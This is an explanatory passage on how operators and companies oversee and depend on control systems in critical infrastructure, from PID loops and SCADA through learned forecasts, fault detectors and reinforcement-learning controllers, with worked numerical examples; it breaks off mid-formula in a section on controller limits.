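# Oversight and dependence in AI systems that control critical infrastructure

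## What do fixed control algorithms do, and what do they leave to people?

Critical infrastructure consists of the physical systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, chemical plants and railways. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control the equipment in these systems. For decades OT has run mostly on fixed algorithms, which are control logic that engineers write and that changes only when someone edits it. Operators watch the system from a control room and step in when something goes wrong. Companies are now adding learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These models forecast, recommend and in some plants act directly. Their effect on the operators' job, and on a company's ability to run its own plant, depends a good deal on how fixed algorithms and operators already share the work.

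### A single loop

A water company might want to keep the level in a small town's supply tank at 2 metres. Water enters the tank through a valve, and households draw it out. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which subtracts it from the target level, called the setpoint. The controller uses the difference, called the error, to compute how far open the valve should be. A motor moves the valve, the level responds, and the sensor measures again. A typical operational technology (OT) system contains many such loops of sensor, controller and actuator (the part that moves something, here the motor), according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency.

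This loop is closed, which means the controller's output acts on the plant without a person approving each action. NIST contrasts this with an open loop, which follows established settings, and with manual mode, in which people do everything. A timer that opens the valve at six every morning, whatever the level, is an example of an open loop.

The usual rule for computing the valve opening is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, by far the most common control algorithm according to the textbook chapter *PID Control*. One way of writing it is

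u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where u is the valve opening in per cent, e is the error in metres, and Kp, Ki and Kd are three numbers that an engineer chooses. The first term depends on the error now, the second on the error added up over time, and the third on how fast the error is changing.

Suppose the fully open valve lets in 10 litres a second and the town draws 4. The valve must then be 40 per cent open to hold the level steady. With Kp = 100 and the other two terms switched off, a 40 per cent opening requires an error of 0.4 metres, because 100 × 0.4 = 40. So the level settles at 1.6 metres. Proportional control alone usually leaves a gap like this, as it does in the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *PID Control of a Tank Level*, a simulation with the same 2-metre setpoint. Doubling Kp halves the gap, but a higher Kp also tends to make a process swing back and forth, and most real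 processes become unstable if Kp is raised far enough.

The integral term removes the remaining error in the level. With Ki = 0.1, an error of 0.4 metres adds 2.4 percentage points to the valve opening every minute. The level rises as the valve opens further, and the integral term stops growing only when the error reaches zero. By then it supplies the whole 40 per cent valve opening.

The town's demand then jumps to 6 litres a second. Shortly afterwards the level is 1.95 metres and falling by a millimetre a second. With Kd = 2,000, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 5, about 40, and 2, so the valve opens to about 47 per cent. The derivative term responds to the speed of the fall before the error is large. The integral term then slowly brings the valve to the 60 per cent that the new demand requires.

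When the town uses more water, the tank level falls and the controller responds without an operator's help. But the level reading is the controller's only input. If the sensor sticks at 1.9 metres, the error stays at 0.1 metres, the integral term keeps growing, and the valve keeps opening until the tank overflows.

### From one loop to a plant

Many of these loops run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that also handles timing, counting and simple rules, such as stopping a pump when its inlet pressure is too low. Larger installations add a layer of supervision. In a distributed control system, which covers a single site such as a refinery or a treatment works, a central controller sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects their data. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems supervise equipment spread over long distances, as in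 pipelines, railways, water networks and power lines. In NIST's example, a control centre polls its field sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, shows operators what is happening and sends new setpoints as needed.

Loops can also nest. An outer loop might compute the inflow that the tank needs and send it as the setpoint to a faster inner loop, which moves the valve until the flow meter shows that inflow.

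In some plants, an optimiser sits above these. It uses a model of the plant that engineers have written from physics (pipe capacities, pump efficiencies, tank volumes) to search for the cheapest setpoints within the limits. For the town's water, it might fill the tank at night, when electricity costs less. Its setpoints change every day with prices and demand, but it is still a fixed algorithm because the equations and the objective stay as the engineers left them.

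The safety layer is independent protection that brings equipment to a safe state whatever the main controller does. On the tank, a separate float switch near the rim could cut off the inflow and prevent the overflow that the stuck sensor causes. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants use safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves and act when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. Engineers grade the functions of these systems by safety integrity level, a measure of how dependable each must be. Designers used to keep these systems physically separate from the controls. NIST notes that some newer products combine the two, sometimes in a single device from one vendor, which lets them share information but makes them less separate.

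Engineers commonly map these layers with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and a team at Purdue University published in 1992. Its original versions described petrochemical and manufacturing plants, so it fits the power grid in the last column only loosely.

| Level | What it holds | In the waterworks | In a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Billing, budgets | Market accounts, company planning |
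| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with stored data | Pump scheduling | Economic dispatch, network studies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or area | SCADA screens and alarms | SCADA, automatic generation control |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC running the PID loop | Generator speed controls, protective relays |
| 0 | Sensors and moving equipment | Level sensor, inlet valve | Generators, circuit breakers, meters |

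Responses get faster and planning horizons shorter down the table towards level 0. The more important property is a rule about failure, which Mustard sets out in *Excerpt #2*, an extract from a book on industrial cybersecurity. Each level must be able to run without the one above it, and the equipment at level 0 must either run safely without its local controller or shut down. A remote optimiser may choose the tank's setpoint, but the control loop must run on site, so that if the connection is lost, the controller keeps working with the last setpoint it received. Mustard adds that some companies have misunderstood the model and built systems that cannot survive a lost network connection or a failed supervisory console. The rule applies to a learned model as much as to an optimiser, because it doesn't depend on how the software at each level was produced.

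### The same layers in a power grid

NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares a grid to a water tank in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021). The water level is the grid's frequency, generators fill the tank, and customers drain it. When supply falls short of demand, the frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz.

Relays are the closest thing the grid has to a safety layer. A protective relay detects a fault and opens a circuit breaker. When frequency falls to a set value, an under-frequency relay disconnects preselected customers within seconds or less to protect the rest of the grid.

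In ordinary operation, governors, the speed controls on generators, respond first to a change in frequency. A typical governor would change a generator's output by its full capacity if frequency were off by 5 per cent, or 3 hertz. A dip of 0.03 hertz therefore raises output by about 1 per cent of capacity, or 5 megawatts for a 500-megawatt unit. This is proportional control, and it has the same defect as in the example of the tank that settled at 1.6 metres. Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz.

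Automatic generation control does that, over roughly one to ten minutes. SCADA typically collects readings every two to six seconds, and from them the software computes how far each company is from meeting its obligations. NERC works through a case. A company has agreed to buy 300 megawatts from its neighbours, and 310 are flowing in, so it is taking 10 too many. Frequency is 60.01 hertz, slightly high, and at that frequency the company's share of the correction is to supply 5 megawatts less than usual. The two partly cancel:

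area control error = (−310 − (−300)) − 10 × (−50) × (60.01 − 60.00) = −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts

The minus sign means that the company should be generating 5 megawatts more, even though the grid as a whole has slightly too much power. An operator looking only at frequency would conclude that the company should generate less.

Economic dispatch is the grid's optimiser. The organisations that run US electricity markets solve it every five minutes to minimise cost within physical limits (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing*, 2023). PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses a ten-minute look-ahead (*RTSCED 5 Minute Dispatch Education*, 2024). Generators receive the results as setpoints. *Real Time 101* (2026), a training deck from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, includes a case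 where one line is limited to 100 megawatts. Not all of the cheapest power can get through, so prices at different points of the network range from $15 to $50 a megawatt-hour.

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch an automatic system and can stop it. Governors and relays finish acting before an operator could read the display, so nobody has ever been in the loop for what they do. Automatic action without a person's approval is therefore not new to the grid, but the people who installed those devices knew in advance what each would do at a given frequency.

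### What operators do

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, lists nine kinds of task on which the grid's reliability depends. They include keeping supply and demand in balance, holding voltage and power flows within limits, and restoring the system after a blackout. Much of the routine work in control rooms is watching software do these things. The rest is harder to describe because it consists of whatever the software doesn't do.

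Handling alarms is a good part of the work left to operators. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, many with a common cause, and Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, points out that ordinary weather can also set off many. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, operators may have to act immediately when one kind of limit is exceeded, within five minutes of a severe frequency deviation, and within thirty minutes when certain voltage limits are exceeded. Their three main remedies are to change what generators produce, reroute power by switching equipment, or cut demand. Choosing among these also means telephoning other companies, since operators at one company often depend on staff at another.

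Before a crew can repair a line during a planned outage, operators need a switching programme, an ordered list of the devices to open and close to cut power to the line while keeping it on elsewhere. Companies run these programmes daily. Two programmes that are harmless separately can conflict when they overlap, and people still do some of the checking for such conflicts.

People also have to handle events that nobody foresaw. During the Texas storm of February 2021, according to Kroposki, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 and an extreme one of 67. Written procedures are of limited help in such conditions. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that operators often consult several documents during one event, that some of these contradict each other, and that many give only general direction and leave operators to choose an action based on their experience.

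*Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) describes a control-room decision as a series of steps in which an operator starts from a measurement, asks whether it is out of bounds and why, works out what will happen if it continues, compares remedies, acts, and checks the result. Fixed algorithms do the measuring and much of the calculation. Finding the cause and deciding what to do have mostly been the operator's job, and the paper reserves the decision for operators with NERC certification.

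Finally, operators take over by hand. NIST recommends that a plant be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, control-room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take over manually. They also describe a problem that predates AI: some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career, yet must stay able to.

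### Why engineers can check fixed logic, and where it fails anyway

The tank's controller consists of three numbers and one equation, so an engineer can calculate before any water flows that proportional control will leave the level 0.4 metres low, and can work out afterwards which term moved the valve. Engineers can trace a PLC's output back to the conditions that set it in much the same way. Such controllers suit the way companies introduce changes to OT. NIST calls for exhaustive testing by both vendor and user before deployment, and for installing changes a little at a time. These tests are most useful if the logic stays the same after it passes them.

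Fixed logic is not necessarily transparent. A PLC program with 30 on-off inputs has more than a billion possible input combinations, and no one tests them all. *PID Control* describes several problems that can affect even a PID loop, including windup. Suppose that a fire raises the town's demand to 12 litres a second, more than the valve can supply, and the error averages half a metre for an hour. The integral term gains 180 percentage points, even though the valve is already fully open. When the fire is out, the valve stays fully open even after the level rises back past 2 metres, because the integral term must first lose its surplus. The remedies are well known and short, but someone has to include them in the program.

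Noise can also cause problems because the derivative term amplifies fast fluctuations. A ripple one hundredth the size of the real signal but a hundred times as fast contributes as much to that term as the signal does. Replacing equipment can cause errors too, because many controllers take a single gain K and an "integral time" Ti instead of separate gains, with Ki = K/Ti. If K is 2 and Ti is 10 seconds, Ki is 0.2. An engineer who enters 1/Ki, which is 5, as the integral time will make the integral action twice as strong as intended.

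Fixed logic is hard to follow in a control room because the system has so many parts. Cassiadoro and colleagues list fourteen critical systems and tools, most of which produce separate outputs that staff have to combine in their heads. Companies commonly calculate a grid's safe limits with one kind of network model and check for violations with another, and errors in these models produce false alarms or, worse, missed ones. Software can also fail without any sign, as an Ohio utility's alarm system did before the August 2003 blackout. The advantage of fixed logic is therefore limited. An engineer with enough time can usually find out why it did what it did, but an operator with minutes to act often cannot.

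### Four steps and four needs

Automation in these plants has moved through four steps:

1. Fixed algorithms control the equipment, and operators supervise.
2. A learned model forecasts or recommends, and a person acts on the advice.
3. A learned controller, meaning a learned model whose output sets valves, setpoints or switches, acts on the plant itself.
4. Language models assist operators, and AI agents, systems usually built on such models, plan tasks and call software tools to carry them out.

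The later steps have not replaced the earlier ones. Kroposki notes that energy systems have used AI for decades. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, places predictive models mainly at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. It reports that some PLCs already run small trained models, for instance to detect anomalies. Language models have also begun to move closer to operations. For example, Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs an AI model on the premises. One control room could easily contain relays with decades-old logic, a learned demand forecast and a language model that summarises alarms. The later steps are not always more dangerous, since a language model that drafts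 the shift report has far less control over the plant than a learned controller on a chlorine valve.

Each step affects four things that the people in charge need. The first is oversight, which depends on what operators have to watch and whether they can recognize a bad output. For the tank, watching the level and the valve position is nearly enough. CISA warns that learned models are harder to explain and that they drift, losing accuracy as conditions in the plant diverge from the training data. A drifting model may keep producing plausible numbers, so operators need other evidence to check them against.

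The second concern is operators' skills. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may fail to notice problems it misses, and may lose the ability to run equipment without it. The tasks that may never come up in an operator's career suggest that fixed automation already carries some of both risks.

A fallback is how a company runs the plant when the usual controller is unavailable or nobody trusts it. If a learned model only chooses setpoints, the PID loops beneath it are still there, and an operator can enter the setpoints by hand. Replacing those loops with a learned controller removes that option, unless the company keeps the old loops in working order.

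The last is organisational dependence, a utility's reliance on outsiders for things it cannot quickly replace. This is already common. NIST describes OT equipment that stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer and is often supported by a single vendor, who may withdraw support if the customer installs other companies' software without approval. But a PLC keeps running its program if the vendor goes out of business, while a model that runs on the vendor's servers would stop.

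## What changes when a learned model advises and a person acts?

A learned model that forecasts or recommends has no direct connection to a valve or a circuit breaker. In power grids, such models predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms, flag readings that may indicate a fault, estimate which transformers are likely to fail, and suggest which switches to open when a line is overloaded. An operator or planner then decides what to do. But some outputs go straight into other software, so an advisory model can change what power stations do before anyone has looked at its output.

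### Training and testing a forecast

To build a solar forecasting model, an engineer collects several years of examples. Each pairs the information available at a given hour, such as a weather forecast and a satellite image, with the solar output that followed. The training software repeatedly predicts the output for each example and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The model learns how much cloud reduces output from these examples, without an engineer writing a rule for it. That relationship is spread across the parameters, so nobody can trace it as they could trace the logic of a PLC.

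The engineer then tests the model on data that the training left out. Data from a later period make a fairer test than randomly chosen hours, because the weather in one hour is usually much like the weather in the next, so random test hours would closely resemble hours in the training data. La Javaness, a French AI company, trained a grid assistant on data from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on June to December 2024, according to its developer Dang in *The Evolution of Grid Operations*.

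The choice of error measure matters too. Suppose one model is wrong by 100 megawatts every hour, while another is exactly right nine hours out of ten and wrong by 1,000 megawatts in the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of 100 megawatts, but the second could leave the grid 1,000 megawatts short.

Quartz Solar is a forecasting tool in the control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid. Conventional weather forecasts update only every few hours and often miss fast changes in cloud, so Quartz adds live satellite images. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, an announcement from the tool's non-profit developer, reports that Quartz halved large errors and was 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's earlier tools. It also gives the saving as £30 million a year. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*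 puts the cost of balancing the British system in 2023/24 at £2,506 million, so the saving would be about 1.2 per cent of that.

A good score on old data doesn't show how well a model will do in a working control room. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes a model that recommends how much spare capacity to hold. NESO planned to test it further by running it alongside the existing tool for up to a year before putting it into daily use. During such a trial, engineers can compare both recommendations with what the grid needed, and a bad recommendation from the new model does no harm.

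### How a forecast error reaches the power stations

Many power stations take hours to start, so a grid company has to arrange much of tomorrow's generation today. Suppose it forecasts 40,000 megawatts of demand for 4 pm and 15,000 megawatts of wind and solar. Other stations must then supply the remaining 25,000 megawatts, called net demand. If unexpected cloud cuts solar output by 2,000 megawatts, the missing power has to come from reserve, the capacity that the company pays to keep available. With only 1,500 megawatts of reserve, operators must get another 500 from neighbouring grids or cut demand. If net demand is lower than forecast, stations have started up unnecessarily, which costs money.

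The size of the reserve often depends on the forecast's own record. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024), a question-and-answer sheet from an industry association, describes how this works in California. Analysts collect past differences between the day-ahead forecasts of demand, wind and solar and what happened in real time. They then use quantile regression to estimate the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the error. For the upper one, the regression looks for the value q that minimises the average of this penalty over past errors e:

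penalty = 0.975 × (e − q) if e is above q, and 0.025 × (q − e) if it is below

The penalty for a megawatt of error above q is 39 times the penalty for a megawatt below it, so the average penalty is lowest when errors exceed q 2.5 per cent of the time. The regression lets q vary with conditions, so it can be higher on a day with a lot of solar in the forecast. If q is 2,000 megawatts for every hour of the year, net demand will still exceed the forecast by more than 2,000 megawatts in about 219 hours.

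The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) buys these reserves hour by hour. Its training slides show the regression running first on demand, wind and solar separately and then on net demand (CAISO, 2025). People still choose how much error to insure against, and they disagree. CAISO's market monitor supports a lower percentile than before and recommends considering further cuts, depending on market results (CAISO DMM, 2026).

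If forecast errors are half as large, a grid needs about half as much reserve. Holding less reserve saves money, but it also leaves less margin to absorb a bad forecast. The calculation assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, so if the model's accuracy suddenly gets worse, the reserve will be too small.

NESO has also tried setting reserve with a learned model. According to its *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*, when the project began in 2021 the company based reserve levels on a statistical analysis of past generation and forecast errors. NESO reports that the new model uses current data and forecasts, and that the control room insisted on an explanation with every recommendation. In *National Energy System Operator*, Smith Institute, the mathematics consultancy that built the model, describes a display of the factors behind each figure and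 a risk setting that experts can adjust. With that display, an operator could at least notice that a high recommendation rests on a wind forecast that no longer looks right.

Closer to real time, there may be no such pause. Nobody approves each new forecast before economic dispatch turns it into setpoints for generators. CAISO (2026) reported that compromised telemetry from one energy storage resource had affected a real-time demand forecast for a whole balancing area. The learned model in such a chain is officially a forecaster, but its output controls the generators through the dispatch software in something close to a closed loop.

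### What grid companies use

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. The same month, PJM (2024) concluded from its own experiments that AI had enormous potential but would take time to fulfill it, and listed five things a company needs to deploy and sustain AI.

By August 2025, ERCOT had built two forecasting tools for its staff. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), one predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers that can vary their demand. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network provides another forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but seven models trained on the same history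 can all be wrong in weather that the history doesn't contain.

PJM was still cautious about AI in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists forecasting, outage planning and transformer health among the possible uses. Planning staff use the deployed tool that Khan describes to help them review applications to connect new power plants. Khan rules out autonomous operation of the grid and writes that operators' discretion matters more than ever.

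### Model drift

Model drift can occur when the system a model forecasts changes after training. Suppose a region has 1,000 megawatts of solar panels when engineers train a forecast model, and households later add 500 more. On a sunny afternoon, when panels produce 60 per cent of their capacity, the model predicts 600 megawatts but the panels produce 900. The forecast is still correct at night, so the average error over a month may look tolerable even though the forecast is 300 megawatts too low on sunny afternoons.

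Drift can also be abrupt. Dang recalls that La Javaness's models did well until the summer of 2024, when a heatwave changed consumption patterns and the team realised it needed better drift detection. New lines and substations can also cause abrupt drift. NESO's review of switching tools describes machine-learning methods as fragile to changes in the network and less accurate on data unlike their training data.

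Engineers can monitor a model in two main ways. The more direct is to compare its predictions with outcomes, separately for different hours, seasons and places, so that accurate predictions at night don't hide errors at noon. This works well for forecasts, whose outcomes are known within hours or days, but poorly for predictions of rare equipment failures, whose outcomes may not be known for years. Engineers can also check whether the inputs still resemble the training data, for instance by comparing the spread of temperatures this month with the spread in the training set. This gives an earlier warning, but unfamiliar inputs do not always produce bad predictions.

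When La Javaness's monitoring detects drift, the system's design calls for training a second version, testing it against the first, and keeping the first if it does better. Retraining has limits, because after a heatwave there may be only two weeks of relevant data, and a model fitted too closely to them could do worse in an ordinary summer. ERCOT expects to keep tuning its models continuously because the grid itself is changing, sometimes very fast. CAISO has started a quarterly forum on short-term forecasting. According to the July slides (CAISO, 2026), staff use it to show market participants how CAISO's demand forecasts and imbalance reserves have performed.

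### Fault detection and false alarms

Engineers can train a fault detector without many examples of faults. An autoencoder, one of the methods in ERCOT's review, is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The alarm doesn't always indicate a fault, because a power transformer running hot during a heatwave may be working as it should.

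Even a detector that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks a day, of which one concerns a true fault. It catches 95 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy readings. On an average day:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- chance that a given alarm is true: 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

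The vendor could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99 per cent.

If an operator spends five minutes on each alarm, the day's 101 alarms take more than eight hours, a whole shift for one person. An operator who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99 times out of 100, and will soon notice this. The absence of an alarm is even more reliable, since only about one in 200,000 of the checks that raise no alarm misses a fault. But the detector still misses a fault about every 20 days, and by then the operator has had little reason to check anything else. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without checking other evidence.

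Engineers can raise the alarm threshold. If that cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and the share of faults caught to 80 per cent, false alarms fall to ten a day and about one alarm in 13 is true, but the detector misses a fault every five days. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how many people are available to check alarms, neither of which the model can determine. For half of all alarms to be true at the original sensitivity, the detector would have to flag fewer than one healthy reading in 10,000.

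Another option is to group related alarms. In a report for the Australian science agency CSIRO, Kelly (2024) describes a prototype that combines alarms, planned outages and market notices into incidents. It learned to do this partly from examples that operators labelled. Kelly expects the amount of data in control rooms to grow while the number of operators stays about the same. Grouping gives operators less to check when twenty alarms come from one broken sensor, but it can also hide an alarm that has a different cause.

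Some errors get too little attention even when no AI is involved. At ERCOT, most anomalies in market prices came from wrong input data for the dispatch software, and rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a learned detector for these problems, and early results indicate that it finds causes faster. This task suits a learned model fairly well because analysts don't have to investigate a suspicious price within five minutes.

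### Suggested switching

Opening or closing switches in a substation reroutes power, which can relieve an overloaded line for much less than paying generators to change their output. Choosing which switches to change is hard because there are so many combinations. A test grid with only 14 substations has 203 distinct switching actions for a single step, and real grids have thousands of nodes.

Grid operators have traditionally relied on experience and a short list of known actions. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that this would not be enough as operators faced more information, more uncertainty and more separate applications. The authors worked at RTE, the French transmission company that ran Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests from 2019 to 2023. Entrants wrote software agents to keep a simulated grid running.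 Many used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in the simulator and is rewarded for good results.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several approaches on the 14-substation grid. Each run lasted up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks, and ended early if the grid failed.

| Agent | Average share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| Basic learned agent | 1.1% |
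| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Learned agent that adjusts generators | 20.7% |
| Learned agent that switches | 40.3% |
| The same with staged training | 51.2% |
| Best earlier type of learned agent, with added rules | 91.8% |
| Learned agent with tree search | 98.4% |

The best agent simulates sequences of switching actions before choosing one, and intervenes only when a line nears its limit. It did best with the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived. In a separate comparison, agents given only line loads learned faster than agents given every available measurement.

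These are large gains, but the average run still fell 127 steps short, which is more than ten hours of a four-week run. The basic learned agent did worse than doing nothing. Zetto and colleagues also note that expert systems with hand-written rules took several top-three places in recent contests. A company that wants switching advice may therefore not need a learned model.

Most tools in control rooms are not learned models. NESO's review found partly developed switching optimisers operating at 13 grid companies. Only a few were at an early stage of adding machine learning, and none was fully integrated with the company's other systems. One conventional tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion costs. The main attraction of learned models is speed, because a trained model can suggest an action without solving the full equations for every candidate action.

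TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, has a tool called GridOptions that finds switching plans by search and optimisation. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. The tool could generate 20 to 30 plans for each day, but operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which staff would review with operators and update perhaps once a month. Even if a learned recommender produced better plans faster, operators would still have to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it.

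La Javaness, a winner of the 2023 contest, designed its assistant to learn from operators' past decisions. It suggests three switching actions, a simulator checks their effects, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects them. Accepted actions go into the training data. This keeps the model current, but if operators mostly accept the first suggestion, the model increasingly trains on its own advice.

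A simulator can show that a suggested plan overloads a line, but not that the model left out a better plan. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, offer a way to measure such omissions. Their algorithm finds every best trade-off between line loading and switching effort within set limits. For a congested day on the Dutch grid, this took under three minutes once the power flows had been calculated. The algorithm found plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search, a common shortcut method, had missed. A company could test a learned recommender against it in the same way. The calculation uses a simplified model of power flow that does not check voltage or stability, so a plan that passes still needs a fuller study.

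Newer projects also measure the effect on operators. AINETUS, an open-source grid assistant from the European project AI4REALNET, combines reinforcement-learning agents with an alarm function and a display for operators (project slides, AI4REALNET, 2026). The project's evaluation plan on CORDIS, the EU's research database, has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, with protocols for assessing workload and trust as well as simulated failures.

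### What this changes for the people in charge

Oversight now includes the models' input data and the record of their errors. An operator can see a tank overflowing, but the screen doesn't show that a forecast is wrong until the forecast hour arrives. Someone has to watch for drift between shifts, and companies must decide who has the authority to withdraw a model that is getting worse.

Operators still make the decisions, so they keep practising many of their old skills. They also need to learn to judge how far to trust a model's stated confidence. If an hourly forecast comes with a range that should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time, the outcome should fall outside that range in about 36 of the 720 hours in a month. If it falls outside in 100 hours, the range is too narrow. If all 36 misses happen on windy afternoons, the range is misleading at those times, even though the monthly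 count is right. ERCOT acknowledges that it has hired and trained staff mainly for knowledge of power systems, so few of them are prepared to develop and use machine-learning tools.

The fallback is comparatively simple at this step. A company can return to its older forecast, hold more reserve and let operators choose switching actions from their usual list. But it has to keep the older forecast running and know how much extra reserve that forecast requires. The Energy Networks Association, which represents British network companies, records availability of over 99.5 per cent for the Open Climate Fix service. At exactly 99.5 per cent, a forecast would be missing for about 44 hours a year.

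The more data and expertise a model needs, the more its operator depends on outsiders. Open Climate Fix delivered its forecast openly and with documentation, which would help NESO if the developer closed, but a replacement team would still need the satellite images and people who can retrain the model. ERCOT built its own forecasting tools. NERC's security standards limit its use of cloud computing, and ERCOT notes that buying enough computing power of its own could be expensive.

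## What changes when a learned controller acts on the plant by itself?

An advisory model leaves the final decision to an operator or a fixed algorithm such as economic dispatch. A learned controller makes that decision itself, and the operator supervises it instead of acting on its advice. Companies have installed such controllers at a Japanese chemical plant, in the cooling systems of buildings and data centres, on gas turbines in Dubai and in Korean waterworks. Some set valves directly, while others only choose setpoints for conventional control loops.

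### How a controller learns from rewards

The best-documented of these controllers use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind many of the grid-switching agents. Its basic terms are easiest to see on the town's water tank, with a pump filling it:

- The state is what the controller knows: the tank level, the hour, the town's demand and the price of electricity.
- The action is the pump speed for the next five minutes.
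- The reward is minus the cost of electricity in those five minutes, with a further deduction if the level leaves the range from 1.5 to 2.5 metres.
- The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. Engineers define the other three, and training produces the policy.

The aim is to maximise reward over time, not just in the next five minutes. A common way of adding it up is

total = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

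where r₁ is the reward one step from now, and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that pumping at 3 am costs $10 and saves $25 of pumping at 6 pm, which is 180 steps later. With γ = 0.999, the saving counts as about $21, so it pays to pump at night. With γ = 0.99, it counts as only $4, and the trained policy will wait for the expensive hour. Nothing in the software is broken in the second case. An engineer chose a number that looked close enough to 1.

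A controller that starts with no knowledge learns by trial and error, so it would have to overflow the tank a few times before it learned to prevent overflows. On a live plant this is dangerous and slow. At one action every five minutes, a million trials take nine and a half years. Siemens Energy estimated that a gas turbine would have had to run for around 100 years to supply the data that reinforcement learning then usually needed, according to Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*.

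Controllers can do some of their learning on live equipment. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent safely learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor within a few hours. But a server floor that is briefly too warm is a much smaller problem than a wrong chlorine dose in a town's drinking water.

One alternative is to train in a simulator, where an overflow does no damage. But the policy will also learn the simulator's errors. If the simulated tank drains faster than the real one, the policy will overfill the real one.

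The other alternative is to train on records of past operation. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, did this for coal-fired boilers, which are too complex to simulate accurately from physics and have parts too hot for some sensors. They trained a neural network on one to two years of records to predict how a boiler would respond, and used it as a simulator. To find out where it was unreliable, they added small random changes to its inputs and threw away simulated steps in which the output varied too much. Where a remaining step was unlike anything in the records, they cut its reward:

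reduced reward = r / (1 + κ·(l − p))

Here p measures how common such a situation is in the records, l is a threshold, and κ sets the strength of the cut. With κ = 0.5, a step that scores 2 below the threshold earns half its normal reward. The policy can still depart from what operators did, but it gains less when this leads to conditions that nobody has recorded.

Records from a well-run plant can be poor training data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a building with less than a year of data, where the existing controller, a fixed algorithm, nearly always did the same thing in the same conditions. The team's model learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the actions, so its predictions were accurate but useless for choosing an action. As part of the remedy, the team trained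 only on data collected while the learned controller was in charge, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. The team therefore had to experiment on the live plant and find a way to limit those experiments.

### Setting limits

The simplest limit is a range for each action. If a chiller's temperature setpoint must lie between 40 and 52°F, the software excludes any setpoint outside that range. Luo and colleagues' controller had 59 limits of this kind, some of which depended on each other. It could satisfy all of them with certainty because they applied to actions it chose.

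Limits on what the plant does in response are harder, because the controller has to predict the response. Luo and colleagues had 24 of these. Every five minutes, their software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that respected the action limits. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, then predicted the energy use and the 24 limited readings for each candidate over the next 15 minutes. A candidate stayed in only if

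μ + α·σ ≤ u

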